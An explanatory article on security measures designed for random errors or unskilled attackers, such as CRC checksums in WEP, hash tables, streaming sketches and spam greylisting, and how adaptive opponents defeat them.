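# Safety measures that assume a fixed or unskilled opponent, and how they fail when the opponent adapts

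## Stationary, unskilled and adaptive opponents

Protective measures guard against accidents, such as noise on a line flipping a digit or a clerk mistyping an account number, and against opponents who gain when the measure fails, such as thieves and spammers. A measure built for accidents usually costs far less than one built for a determined enemy, and it often stops many careless attackers too. But it can work for years and then fail suddenly when somebody studies it.

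The best-known names for the two situations, Murphy's computer and Satan's computer, come from computer security. Murphy's computer, named after the law that whatever can go wrong will go wrong, is an ordinary machine with ordinary faults. *Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, looks at cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which, for example, a cash machine and a bank establish who is asking for money. Such an exchange may have only about five messages, but it is hard to get right because an opponent who controls the network can alter, withhold or replay any of them. The designer is in effect programming Satan's computer, whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Mistakes in these protocols can survive for years. A protocol that Denning and Sacco proposed in 1982 contained a disastrous flaw that nobody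 noticed for twelve years, and a flaw in one of Needham's own protocols lasted seventeen. Ordinary use does little to reveal such flaws, because noise practically never produces a well-formed message in somebody else's name.

Schneier restated this contrast in a 2001 foreword to Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*. A reliable program must work despite random errors, while a secure one must work even when an intelligent and malicious adversary is trying to make it fail in the worst way at the worst time, "again and again". His description combines intelligence with persistence, which are worth treating separately.

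A stationary opponent is a source of harm whose behaviour does not change in response to the safety measure, such as random noise or a fixed list of attacks in a laboratory test. An unskilled opponent is an attacker who uses ready-made methods and does not work out how the measure functions. Guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre describes a similar category, "commodity" capability, meaning tools and techniques that are openly available on the internet and relatively simple to use. An adaptive opponent changes its attempts in response to the measure or to the results of earlier attempts.

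An opponent can be adaptive in this last sense without having a mind. An antibiotic kills the susceptible bacteria in a patient and the resistant ones multiply, so the drug shapes the next generation even though no bacterium understands anything. A brilliant attacker who cannot inspect the measure and gets only one attempt cannot adapt to it. Adaptation depends on feedback. A lock with four ten-digit wheels has 10,000 settings, and a thief trying them in turn needs about 5,000 tries on average. If each wheel clicks at its correct digit, a thief of the same intelligence needs at most 40.

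Unskilled opponents can also adapt in a limited way. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes an attacker, probably one person or a small group, who relied on commercial AI services throughout and got into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries within about five weeks by exploiting weak passwords and exposed login pages. AWS rated the attacker's underlying skill as low to medium, since the attacker could not diagnose failed attempts and struggled whenever conditions differed from the plan. But on meeting a well-defended network, the attacker moved on to a less protected one and used the same methods there. Moving from a protected target or method to a less protected one is called displacement, and to the owner of the well-defended network it looks as if the defence has completely succeeded.

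### Average loss and worst-case loss

Böhme and Moore (2013) explain in *A Brief Introduction to Information Security* that a safety analysis can often use average failure rates from historical data. This approach does not work for security, because attackers can anticipate any simple probabilistic rule and act accordingly. Security engineers have traditionally prepared for the worst case instead.

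Write L(d,a) for the loss when a defence d meets an attack a. If each attack a makes up a share q(a) of all attacks, the average loss is

E[L(d,a)] = Σ q(a) · L(d,a),

and the worst-case loss is the largest value that L(d,a) takes for any attack, max over a of L(d,a). The same defence can do very well on one measure and very badly on the other. Suppose attackers can use three routes, and count a loss of 1 for every attack that gets through.

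| Route | Share of attacks | Share the filter stops | Getting through, out of 10,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 99% | 90 |
| B | 9% | 90% | 90 |
| C | 1% | 10% | 90 |

The filter stops 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.09 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 97.3% of attacks, an average loss of 0.027. Its worst-case loss is 0.90, on route C. If all the attackers move to C, the unchanged filter stops only 10%, and 9,000 attacks get through instead of 270. If only one attacker in ten switches to C and the rest keep to the old mix, the average loss still rises to about 0.114, more than four times what it was.

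The last column shows that each route lets through 90 attacks, so a defender who counts incidents can easily overlook the weakness of C. If the defender can make only one improvement, raising the filter's success on A from 99% to 99.5% prevents 45 incidents, and raising it on C from 10% to 60% prevents 50. The two improvements lower the average by nearly the same amount. Against opponents who can change route, however, improving A leaves the worst case at 0.90, whereas improving C lowers it to 0.40.

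Few attackers used C before the filter existed, perhaps because A was cheaper and worked just as well. The filter changes that comparison. If a successful attack is worth G, an attempt with A now brings in 0.01G on average and an attempt with C brings in 0.90G, so attackers gain by switching to C whenever an attempt with it costs less than 0.89G more than one with A. The mix q(a) therefore depends on d, and figures collected before a defence is in place reflect the choices of opponents who were not yet facing it.

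The worst-case measure avoids this problem because it does not use the mix. However, the maximum has to cover every attack the opponent could make, including those nobody has thought of, and a defender can compute it only over the attacks they have listed. The worst result on the list is therefore a lower bound on the true worst case. If there is a route D that the defender has not heard of, the true worst case may be higher than 0.90.

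### Repeated attempts

Most opponents can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all of k attempts fail with probability (1−p)^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1−p)^k.

On route A, where p is 1%, an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through within 69 attempts, a 63% chance within 100 and a 99.3% chance within 500. A filter that stops 99% of attacks therefore only delays an attacker who can keep trying at no cost or risk.

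Independence is a strong assumption, and it can fail in either direction. Suppose 1% of attackers have a tool that always beats the filter, and the other 99% have tools that never do. If each attacker tries once, 1% of attempts succeed, as before, but repeating the attempt a thousand times doesn't change any attacker's result. When attackers differ in their chances, putting the average p into the formula overstates how much repetition helps. Unskilled opponents with a single ready-made tool are often close to this case.

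An attacker who learns from failed attempts has a better chance on later ones. If the chance of success on the i-th attempt is p_i, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1−p_1)(1−p_2)…(1−p_k). An attacker who starts at 1% and gains one percentage point with every failure has a 43% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. If the chance stayed at 1%, the figure would be under 10%. The defender can respond to failures too. A bank that blocks a card after three wrong PINs limits the attacker to three attempts, and failed attempts may also expose the attacker. A success rate per attempt therefore means little without knowing how many attempts the opponent gets and what each side learns from a failure.

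### Threat models and Kerckhoffs's principle

Security engineers describe an opponent in a threat model, which states who the opponent is, what it knows, what it can do and how much it can spend. Böhme and Moore divide the model into goals, knowledge and capabilities. Under goals, they distinguish a targeted attacker, who wants one particular system and gains nothing from any other, from an opportunistic attacker, who gains from any success and may therefore concentrate on weak targets. A better lock than the neighbour's can be enough against an opportunistic attacker but may be worth very little against a targeted one. Capabilities include computing power, time, and whether the attacker can only read messages or also change them.

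Engineers in other fields also state assumptions, such as that the load on a bridge will stay below some figure. According to Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, the environment in most engineering is passive, so the assumptions stay true for a while, whereas in security the environment actively works to make them false. This is a good reason to write them down. Anderson and Needham, drawing on their collection of broken protocols, also urged designers to be explicit about their starting assumptions and goals. One of their examples is a prepayment electricity meter whose designers protected the amount of money encoded on each token but not the tariff. A token with a false tariff of a fraction of a cent per unit kept the meter running almost forever.

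Cryptographers normally assume that the opponent knows how a system works. The Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published six principles for military telegraph ciphers in 1883. The second, as translated in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), is that the system must not require secrecy and the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. In the modern version, a cipher's security must lie only in the choice of its keys. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later gave a shorter form, "the enemy knows the system". Designers don't have to publish a design under this principle, but they should work as though the opponent already had it. The practical reason is that secrets leak, and a leaked key is much easier to replace than a leaked design built into thousands of machines.

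Kerckhoffs's principle also addresses much of the problem of adaptation. An opponent who already knows the full design can learn nothing more about it by probing, so a system that withstands this opponent will also withstand one who has to discover the design by trial and error. The cipher must still prevent repeated queries from revealing the keys.

Pavlovic thinks the principle goes too far. Modern cryptography assumes that attackers have limited computing power but unlimited programming ability, so if an algorithm exists that would break the system, the attacker is presumed to find it. Real attackers have to think of the algorithm first, which takes time and talent. Pavlovic also objects that the usual game is one-sided, because attackers may query the system while the system learns nothing about them. Both points are fair descriptions of practice, since defenders do hide things and study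 their enemies. But Pavlovic only sketches a theory to replace the principle, and gives no method for telling how long a particular piece of obscurity will hold. Defenders who rely on obscurity should at least recognize that they are betting on the opponent's talent.

### Choosing a weaker threat model

Assuming a fixed or unskilled opponent is often sensible. Taken literally, preparing for the worst case means that a system with one unblocked attack is no better than a system that blocks none. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) shows that this cannot be right for everyone. Herley put the number of internet users at two billion, and it has grown a good deal since. Even if there were two million attackers, users would outnumber them a thousand to one, so most users cannot each have an attacker who persistently targets them. Most people also ignore most security advice and are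 not regularly harmed.

Herley's explanation is economic. An attacker who wants money needs an expected gain greater than the cost, which includes finding victims and turning access into cash. Attacks that cost little more for a million targets than for a thousand, such as mass phishing, reach everyone, so everyone needs a defence against them. Attacks that take effort per target are harder to make profitable. Suppose one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker must succeed once in 20 attempts to break even. The attacker then needs a visible feature that is 500 times more common among the worthwhile targets than among the rest. Such features are rare, so many technically feasible attacks lose money. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank password based on the name of the customer's dog. Knowing the name may open an occasional account, but finding out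 a million dogs' names costs far more than the information is worth. The argument covers only attackers who want a profit. A government or a former spouse may attack even at a loss.

Records of actual attacks are consistent with a frugal opponent. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, analysed two million attack signatures that the security firm Symantec had recorded on its customers' machines. They argue that mass attackers put off the fixed cost of developing a new attack for as long as the old one remains profitable. About 20% of pairs of attacks 1,000 days apart used the same exploit, so these attackers do adapt, but slowly. Allodi and his colleagues concede that a shortage of people able to write exploits could produce a similar pattern. They also contrast web attackers with criminals who target chip-and-PIN cards and update their few methods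 rapidly.

False alarms are another reason for restraint. Suppose the 10,000 attacks in the three-route example arrive alongside a million legitimate requests, and a stricter check would stop 90% of attacks on route C instead of 10%, but also block 0.5% of legitimate requests. With the original mix of attacks, the check would stop 80 more attacks and block 5,000 legitimate requests, which few businesses would accept. If all the attackers moved to C, it would stop 8,000 more attacks with the same 5,000 false alarms, so whether the check is worth having depends almost entirely on whether the opponents adapt.

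Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme deliberately assumes a less capable attacker. It certifies organisations that have five basic controls, including firewalls and software updates. According to Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), the scheme addresses the most common attacks from the internet, carried out by people using tools readily available online. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* compares the typical attack to a thief checking whether a front door is unlocked. UK government guidance for buyers states that the scheme is not meant for more advanced, targeted attacks.

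The evidence for it is good within those limits. Pye Tait Consulting cite a 2015 study in which the controls dealt with 99% of vulnerabilities open to attack from the internet, compared with none when the controls were absent. Like the 97.3% above, that figure is an average over a list. In the UK government's *Businesses urged to "lock the door" on cyber criminals* (February 2026), ministers cited 92% fewer insurance claims from organisations with the controls in place as proof that the scheme works. Some of the difference may arise because organisations that seek a certificate are more careful to begin with. Cooper's *Mind the security gap* (2023) points to high-profile compromises at organisations that held the certificate at the time. According to the NCSC, however, the scheme grew out of an investigation by CESG, one of its forerunners, into attacks on several large organisations, in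 which capable attackers had used unremarkable techniques that at least one of the five controls would have stopped. Basic measures therefore stop some skilled opponents too, at least while easier methods still work for them.

A threat model that assumes unskilled opponents can go out of date, because skill spreads. Anderson and Needham describe a British bank that stored encrypted PINs on its cash cards without tying them to the account number. One criminal discovered how to draw on other people's accounts and taught others how to do it. Greylisting against spam and some safeguards on AI models also depend on opponents lacking skill or patience, so they may become less effective if AI now supplies either.

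The evidence is divided on whether AI makes unskilled attackers more capable. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels and found that AI had mostly helped people who were already skilled, while beginners got more use from ready-made scripts. Use of AI coding tools rose sharply on the forums after January 2026, but beginners kept complaining that the tools produced little without expertise. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of an underground fraud forum, found only 8 mentions of AI among more than 1,000 events in the stages where fraudsters carry out a fraud and extract the money. By contrast, practitioners who fight online abuse report in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) that scams now take less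 skill and cost less.

Part of the disagreement comes from looking at different crimes. Hughes and colleagues themselves found that AI was most disruptive in running fake accounts and in writing approach e-mails and social frauds. On Herley's account, tailored fraud did not scale because each victim took too much effort, such as personal research. AI can plausibly remove much of that work without making the fraudster more skilled. The attacker in the AWS case gained reach this way but still could not get past a network that departed from the plan. Defences against unskilled opponents rely on that inability, which would disappear if the attacker's AI could diagnose the failures itself.

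## Checksums and hash tables built for random input

Some protective measures assume no opponent at all. The checksum on a network packet and the hash table inside a web server have mathematical guarantees that hold for random input. Engineers then used both where strangers could choose the input, and the guarantees no longer held. The mathematics is simple enough to show which step an opponent breaks and what a repair requires.

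### What a CRC detects

A cyclic redundancy check, or CRC, is a short number that a sender computes from a message and attaches to it. The receiver repeats the computation, and a different result means something changed in transit. The computation is long division on binary digits, with XOR in place of subtraction. XOR compares two strings digit by digit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. The sender adds zeros to the end of the message, divides by a fixed number called the generator, and keeps the remainder, which has 32 binary digits in CRC-32.

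The generator 1011 gives a remainder of only three bits. Suppose the message 0001 stands for a payment of 1. Appending three zeros gives 0001000, and the division takes one step: 1000 XOR 1011 = 0011. The CRC is therefore 011, and the sender transmits 0001011.

Noise flips some of these seven digits. The receiver misses the damage only if the pattern of flipped digits is a multiple of the generator, because such a pattern leaves no remainder. Of the 128 possible patterns, 16 are multiples (including the one that flips nothing), or 1 in 8. Each extra digit in the remainder halves this share, so CRC-32 misses about 1 in 2^32 (4.3 billion) random corruptions, however long the message. It also catches every burst of errors up to 32 digits long, and real noise often comes in bursts.

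The figure of 1 in 2^32 treats all patterns as equally likely. An opponent can pick the pattern, and the CRC makes this easy because it is linear. If x is the message and d the pattern of changes, then

crc(x XOR d) = crc(x) XOR crc(d).

Suppose somebody wants to turn the payment of 1 into a payment of 9, which is 1001 in binary.

| | Message | CRC |
|---|---|---|
| Original, x | 0001 | 011 |
| Change, d | 1000 | 101 |
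| Altered, x XOR d | 1001 | 110 |

Since 011 XOR 101 = 110, the opponent can correct the old CRC by XORing it with the CRC of the change. The small CRC here starts from zero. CRC-32 normally starts from another fixed value, but the correction still works because this only adds a constant that is the same for all messages of the same length.

### CRC-32 in early Wi-Fi

If a message is unencrypted, a forger can change it and compute a new CRC without exploiting linearity. Linearity matters when the message is encrypted, as it was in WEP (Wired Equivalent Privacy), the security scheme of the early Wi-Fi standard. WEP relied on CRC-32 to prevent tampering, one of its three main goals. The sender attached the CRC to the message and XORed both with a keystream, a sequence of pseudorandom bits that a cipher generated from a secret key and a public number sent with each packet. An outsider could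 read neither the message nor its CRC, so the checksum looked safe.

In 2001, *Intercepting Mobile Communications*, by Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner, showed that an attacker could alter an encrypted message without the checksum revealing the change. Flipping a bit of a message encrypted this way flips the same bit of the decrypted message. An attacker could therefore XOR a change d onto the encrypted message and crc(d) onto the encrypted checksum, and the receiver would decrypt an altered message with a valid CRC. The attacker needed neither the key nor the original message, so the attack worked equally well on the version that manufacturers had begun to sell with a 104-bit key instead of a 40-bit one.

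Because WEP did not protect against tampering, attackers could also read encrypted messages. An attacker could alter a packet's encrypted destination address so that the access point decrypted the packet and forwarded it to the attacker's machine. Another method needed only the receiver's acknowledgements. Internet packets carry a second checksum, and a computer acknowledges a packet only if that checksum is correct. By altering a well-chosen pair of bits and watching for an acknowledgement, the attacker learned one bit of the message, and repeated attempts revealed almost all of it.

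Borisov and his colleagues intercepted traffic with ordinary wireless cards after changing the driver settings. They expected that injecting altered packets would take a concerted effort to modify a card's built-in software. But this work had to be done only once, since whoever did it could post the modified software for people with much less skill.

A non-linear checksum would not have been enough. Anyone who knows the full content of one packet can recover its keystream, and WEP receivers had to accept repeated public numbers, so an attacker could reuse the keystream to encrypt a new message with its correct checksum. This works with any checksum that outsiders can compute. Borisov and colleagues therefore recommended a message authentication code (MAC), which computes a tag from the message and a secret key. The definition of a secure MAC in *SipHash* (Aumasson and Bernstein, 2012) already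 accounts for an adaptive opponent, because it requires that an attacker who has seen the tags of many messages, perhaps of the attacker's own choosing, still cannot guess the tag of any other message.

CRCs remain a good defence against noise. According to cypherpunks.ca's *Message Authentication in WEP*, a lower layer of the Wi-Fi protocol already had a CRC to detect random errors. WEP's own checksum was therefore needed only to stop deliberate changes, which it could not do.

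### Hash tables and chosen keys

A hash table stores items so that a program can find them quickly. A hash function turns each key, such as a user name, into a number, and the number determines which of many short lists, or buckets, will hold the item. With as many buckets as keys, random keys spread out so well that storing n of them takes about n steps. If every key lands in one bucket, the program has to compare each new key with all the earlier ones, which takes

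0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2 steps,

or about n²/2. For n = 100,000 that is 5 billion steps instead of 100,000. Programmers can ignore this case if keys are random. With 100,000 buckets, the chance that 100,000 random keys all share the first one's bucket is a decimal point followed by almost 500,000 zeros and then a 1.

Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, deliberately caused the collisions that slow a hash table down. They assumed that the attacker could read the program's source code, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle. Common hash functions were built for speed, and about an hour of computing was enough to find some 100,000 colliding strings for each of two versions of the programming language Perl. They also attacked Squid, which stores copies of web pages, and Bro, which watches network traffic for intruders.

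| Program | Input | Time, harmless input | Time, colliding input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perl 5.6.1 | about 90,000 strings | under 2 seconds | 6,506 seconds |
| Perl 5.8.0 | about 90,000 strings | under 2 seconds | 6,838 seconds |
| Bro | about 64,000 packets | 0.86 minutes | 44.5 minutes |
| Squid | about 143,000 web addresses | 10.55 minutes | 14.57 minutes |

Strings designed to attack one version of Perl were harmless to the other, so they did damage only when they matched the hash function. The result for Bro is the most worrying, because Bro is itself a defence. The attack cut its speed from 1,200 packets a second to 24, and traffic slower than a dial-up modem's made it drop 71% of what it should have examined, which could hide a second attack. Squid slowed by only about 1.7 milliseconds per request. Crosby and Wallach ran these tests on their own machines, so the figures show what an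 attacker could do, but aren't evidence of real attacks.

Some programs had limits that reduced the damage from the attack. The web server Apache accepted at most 100 header fields per request by default, which kept the work to about 100²/2, or 5,000, comparisons. Since 1999, Bernstein's program for caching internet addresses had stopped searching a list after 100 entries, and a comment in the code gave "hash flooding" as the reason. That limit works for a cache because a cache can discard items, but most programs have to keep everything they receive.

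Crosby and Wallach proposed fixing the problem with universal hashing, a technique from 1979. When the program starts, it uses a random secret key to pick one hash function from a large family. For any two different strings, the chance of picking a function that makes them collide is very small. Textbooks already recommended universal hashing for hostile settings, but it was not standard practice. Speed was a common objection, though in a trial with Perl a universal function changed running times by only about 10% in either direction.

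The problem was still widespread eight years later, when Klink and Wälde demonstrated the attack on several common web platforms in December 2011. According to Aumasson and Bernstein, 500 kilobytes of chosen form data kept a PHP server busy for a minute. oCERT (2011), a body that coordinated reports of software flaws, blamed predictable collisions and the lack of a limit on the number of parameters in a request. *More CVEs?* (Seifried, 2011) listed flaws affecting PHP, Ruby, JRuby, Jetty and Plone.

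### Keys that leak

Adding a secret key did not always help. In April 2012 Python introduced an option that randomised its hash function with a 128-bit key, and Aumasson and Bernstein recovered the key efficiently from only two outputs. In November 2012, *Multiple implementations denial-of-service via MurmurHash algorithm collision* (Barisani, 2012) reported predictable collisions in MurmurHash, another family of hash functions that several languages used.

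Aumasson and Bernstein also questioned the universal function that Crosby and Wallach had recommended. Looking up a string takes slightly longer if its bucket already holds another one, so an attacker who measures response times can discover that two strings m and m′ collide. The recommended function was linear, as a CRC is, so adding any multiple of m′ − m to m gives another colliding string. After finding a moderate number of collisions through timing, the attacker can solve a set of equations for the part of the key that matters. Some programs make the attack even easier by listing their entries in order of hash value.

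Aumasson and Bernstein designed SipHash in response. It is a pseudorandom function, which means that nobody without the key should be able to tell its outputs from random numbers, even after seeing the outputs for strings they chose themselves. Aumasson and Bernstein assumed the worst possible leak, in which the attacker learns the bucket of every string submitted. On one of their test machines, SipHash took 141 processor cycles to hash a 16-byte string. Two fast functions without this protection took 82 and 126 cycles, and MD5, an older cryptographic function, took 600. Donenfeld's Linux kernel documentation, *SipHash*, presents it as a replacement for some uses of older functions.

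An attacker can still find collisions by trial and error, but has to send about n² strings to get n that fall in the same bucket of a table with n buckets. For n = 100,000, that means 10 billion strings, compared with 100,000 if the function were predictable.

Two known SipHash outputs are normally enough to identify the key, but finding it by brute force takes about 2^127 evaluations on average. Two outputs of Python's function were also enough to identify its key, but that key was easy to calculate. A key can therefore stay secret no matter how many outputs an attacker sees, as long as computing the key from them is infeasible.

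### Oblivious and adaptive adversaries

The guarantee for a universal hash function covers two strings that somebody chose before the program drew its key. Computer scientists call an opponent who has to choose this early an oblivious adversary. Such an opponent may be brilliant and may know the whole algorithm except for its random choices. The usual guarantee for a randomised algorithm is that

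for every input x, Pr(the answer on x is wrong) ≤ δ,

where the probability is over the algorithm's random choices and δ is small. Bad inputs may exist for every set of random choices, but they differ from one set to the next, and the opponent cannot know which set will come up. An adaptive adversary sees answers first and then chooses the next input. That input now depends on the random choices, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

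*The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) describes a simple attack on an algorithm that keeps each number it receives with a probability of 1% and uses the sample to estimate the median. The opponent submits 0.5 and watches whether the algorithm keeps it. If it does, the opponent makes every later number higher, and if not, lower. The opponent then repeats this with the midpoint of the remaining range. After 10,000 numbers, the sample contains about 100, and they are exactly the 100 smallest. Their median has a rank of about 50 instead of 5,000. Each halving adds a binary digit, so the attack needs numbers with up to about 10,000 binary digits. *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues, 2020) cites a proof that when precision is limited, random sampling is quite robust if the sample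 is slightly larger.

Linear sketches are much more fragile. A sketch is a small summary of data too large to store, such as the number of packets x_i that each of n computers has sent. One classic sketch gives each computer a random sign s_i, either +1 or −1, and stores only the total of s_i·x_i. The square of this total is, on average, the sum of the squares x_i². For counts of 3 and 4, equal signs give 7² = 49 and opposite signs give 1² = 1, which average to 25 = 3² + 4². Averaging the squares of many such totals makes the estimate accurate. But if the data can include negative entries, someone who knows the signs can choose entries that match them. If 10,000 entries of size 1 each have the same sign as their s_i, the total is 10,000, so the estimate is 100 million, while the true sum of squares is 10,000.

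A linear sketch multiplies a vector of n entries by a matrix with r rows and stores the r results. *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* (Hardt and Woodruff, 2012) proves that no linear sketch with r well below n can keep estimating the vector's length (the square root of the sum of squares) on a polynomial number of adaptively chosen inputs, even to within a large constant factor B. The only exceptions have r within a small multiple of log(nB) of n, so they save almost nothing over storing the data.

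Their proof is an attack that uses only the sketch's answers. The opponent submits random vectors and notes which ones the algorithm reports as long. On average, these lean very slightly towards the directions that the matrix measures. Combining many of them produces a vector that lies almost entirely within those directions, and further rounds reveal nearly all the remaining measured directions. The opponent can then submit long vectors perpendicular to the measured directions, for which the sketch stores the same zeros as for an empty input. The attack takes polynomial time, so a cryptographic key cannot protect a linear sketch the way SipHash protected hash tables.

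For CountSketch, a popular method of finding the largest entries, the polynomial number of queries needed for an attack is small enough to matter in practice. In *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs*, Cohen, Lyu and colleagues (2022) broke the classic version with a number of queries roughly proportional to the sketch's size. The guarantee of their improved version holds for a number of queries roughly proportional to the square of its size.

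### Restoring the guarantee

An algorithm that makes no random choices has none for an opponent to discover, but for many of these problems it needs memory proportional to n. For streams in which data is added but never deleted, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues found repairs that need less memory. In the first, sketch switching, the algorithm runs several independent sketches and publishes a rounded answer from one. It keeps that answer until the true value has changed by a noticeable factor, then publishes a new one from a fresh sketch. The opponent therefore learns very little about any sketch still in use.

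The number of sketches needed depends on how often the answer can change. A count that grows from 1 to a million can rise by 10% only about 145 times, so about 145 sketches would be enough. For counting distinct items, a refined version needs only about (1/ε)·log(1/ε) times as much memory as the best ordinary algorithm, where ε is the permitted relative error. The second repair uses a single sketch with a tiny chance of error. Rounding leaves few possible sequences of answers, so an opponent reacting to them can produce only a limited number of streams, and the sketch can be reliable on all of them at once. If the opponent has limited computing power, a pseudorandom function makes distinct-item counting robust with almost no extra memory.

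Differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to published statistics to avoid exposing any individual's record, can also hide an algorithm's random choices. Woodruff and Zhou report that it gives a quadratic saving in memory over the earlier repairs. None of these methods helps against an opponent who can read the algorithm's memory directly. In that case, estimating a vector's length generally takes memory proportional to the size of the input.

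Deletions are harder to handle, because a value that can fall as well as rise may change any number of times, and each change would use up a sketch. Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, gave a robust algorithm for long streams with deletions whose memory grows more slowly than n, which many researchers had believed impossible. They point out that linear sketches fail because they draw all their randomness at the start, and a patient opponent gradually works it out. Their algorithm starts new sketches mid-stream. It estimates the old and new data separately and adds the results, which is accurate if the vectors representing the old and new data are nearly perpendicular. The algorithm checks the sum against an older sketch. If the sum is wrong, the new data must overlap with the old, and the algorithm uses the overlap to improve its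 later estimates, so the older sketch has to correct only a few answers.

That method needed memory proportional to 1/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. In November 2026, Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues reduced this to 1/ε², the same as for an oblivious adversary, in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*. The computer program Lean checked their proof. For an error of 1%, the factor falls from 100 million to 10,000.

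The same paper covers a case in which nobody is hostile. A scientist who tests hypotheses on one sample, and lets each result suggest the next question, gradually fits the questions to chance features of that sample. Answering 10,000 such questions to within 0.01 would take about 100 million observations if each question had a fresh sample, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The earlier method of adding noise to the answers needed about 1 million, and the new method needs about 20,000.

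## Greylisting against spam

Greylisting is a publicly documented defence against spam. It has no secret key or mathematical guarantee, and a spammer can beat it by resending the same message a few minutes later. Evan Harris proposed it under this name in 2003, and in 2015 it still stopped some of the world's largest sources of spam.

### How greylisting and nolisting work

When one mail server contacts another, it gives the sender's and recipient's addresses before it sends the text. A greylisting server records both, along with the internet address (IP address) of the connecting machine. If the combination is new, the server replies with a temporary error, the kind an overloaded server gives. An ordinary mail server keeps the message in a queue and tries again later. If the same combination comes back after a minimum wait, the greylisting server accepts the message and records the sender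 so that later mail from it passes without delay.

Many spam programs don't queue failed messages to retry them. After an error, they move on to the next address, because volume matters far more than reliability in spamming, as Kucherawy and Crocker explain in the internet standard *Email Greylisting* (2012). They recommend accepting retries that arrive between one minute and 24 hours after the first attempt.

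Nolisting relies on a different shortcut taken by some spam programs, which try only the first of a domain's mail servers. A domain such as example.com lists its mail servers in order of priority, and senders are supposed to try them in that order. The domain's owner puts a machine that accepts no mail at the top and a working server below it, so the main server appears to be down. A proper mail server then tries the next one, and legitimate mail arrives without delay, but these spam programs never reach the working server.

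Greylisting therefore assumes that a spam program will not return to the same recipient from the same IP address after the minimum wait, and nolisting assumes that it will contact only the first server. Both assumptions concern the behavior of existing programs, since any competent programmer could write one that follows the standard. A spammer whose program does not retry may be unskilled, or may understand greylisting but think evading it is not worth the trouble. A mail server cannot distinguish between these cases, but the difference affects how long the measure will last, because a spammer who only finds adapting unprofitable will adapt once it becomes profitable.

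### Predictions and early measurements

In June 2003, Harris told a group of anti-spam researchers that greylisting was over 97% effective and resistant to adaptation. The tests covered a few small mail servers with fewer than 100 users. In *The Next Step in the Spam Control War*, Harris (2003) expected spammers to try to get round greylisting eventually, but argued that doing so would expose them to other defences. A spammer who has to retry must keep using the same IP address for longer, which gives blacklist operators more time to list it.

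Levine (2011), in *Greylisting Still Works*, reports that critics thought spammers could easily adapt, either by adding retries to their programs or by sending everything twice, since infected computers cost them so little. Levine checked these predictions against a mail server's logs. Of about 432,000 machines that the server had greylisted over the past year, 68% never came back. In a recent week, the figure was only 49% of about 24,500. Levine attributed the difference to the shutdown of several botnets, networks of infected computers that send spam on command, whose programs evidently did not retry. If that is right, greylisting became less effective without any spammer adapting, because the crudest senders had disappeared and the rest made up a larger share.

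Levine's second post, a month later, covered 10,616 machines over one week. About 36% never retried, and another 32% tried again within a minute, which was too soon for Levine's server, so about two thirds of the machines delivered nothing. Many of the 32% were probably sending separate messages rather than retrying, since some spam programs send several messages a few seconds apart. These are counts of machines at a single site and may include a few legitimate senders, but they are hard to reconcile with the view that spammers had already adapted.

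The same logs gave little support to Harris's argument about blacklists, because greylisting worked almost entirely by stopping spam programs that did not retry. Only 5.3% of the machines were on a blacklist when they came back, and Levine thought that even this overstated the benefit, because many of them seemed to be sending a different message, which the server would have greylisted again. A reader objected that a blacklist has little time to catch up if most retries come within five minutes, but the few machines that got through and were later blacklisted were listed hours or days afterwards, longer than any reasonable server would delay mail.

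### Eleven spam programs in a laboratory

Logs from one server cannot show which spammers have adapted, so Pagani, De Astis and colleagues (2016) ran the spammers' own software in *Measuring the Role of Greylisting and Nolisting in Fighting Spam*. They collected 11 samples from four malware families that, according to the security firm Symantec, had sent 93% of botnet spam in 2014. They ran each sample on an isolated Windows machine and redirected all its mail to their own server. To test greylisting, they ran each sample three times, with minimum waits of 5 seconds, 300 seconds and six hours.

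| Family | Samples | Share of botnet spam | Greylisting | Nolisting | Servers it contacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutwail | 3 | 46.90% | stopped it | failed | only the last on the list |
| Kelihos | 6 | 36.33% | failed | stopped it | only the first |
| Darkmailer | 1 | 7.21% | stopped it | failed | all, in the proper order |
| Darkmailer v3 | 1 | 2.58% | stopped it | failed | all, in the proper order |

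Each family got past exactly one of the two measures. The four families sent 93% of botnet spam, and botnets sent 76% of the world's spam, so the families accounted for about 71% of the total. The paper therefore concludes that one measure or the other stops over 70% of the world's spam. Greylisting alone would stop about 43%, and nolisting alone about 28%. These percentages depend on Symantec's estimates of spam shares and on a handful of samples, although all the samples within a family behaved alike. They also apply only if every mail server uses both measures and no spammer adapts.

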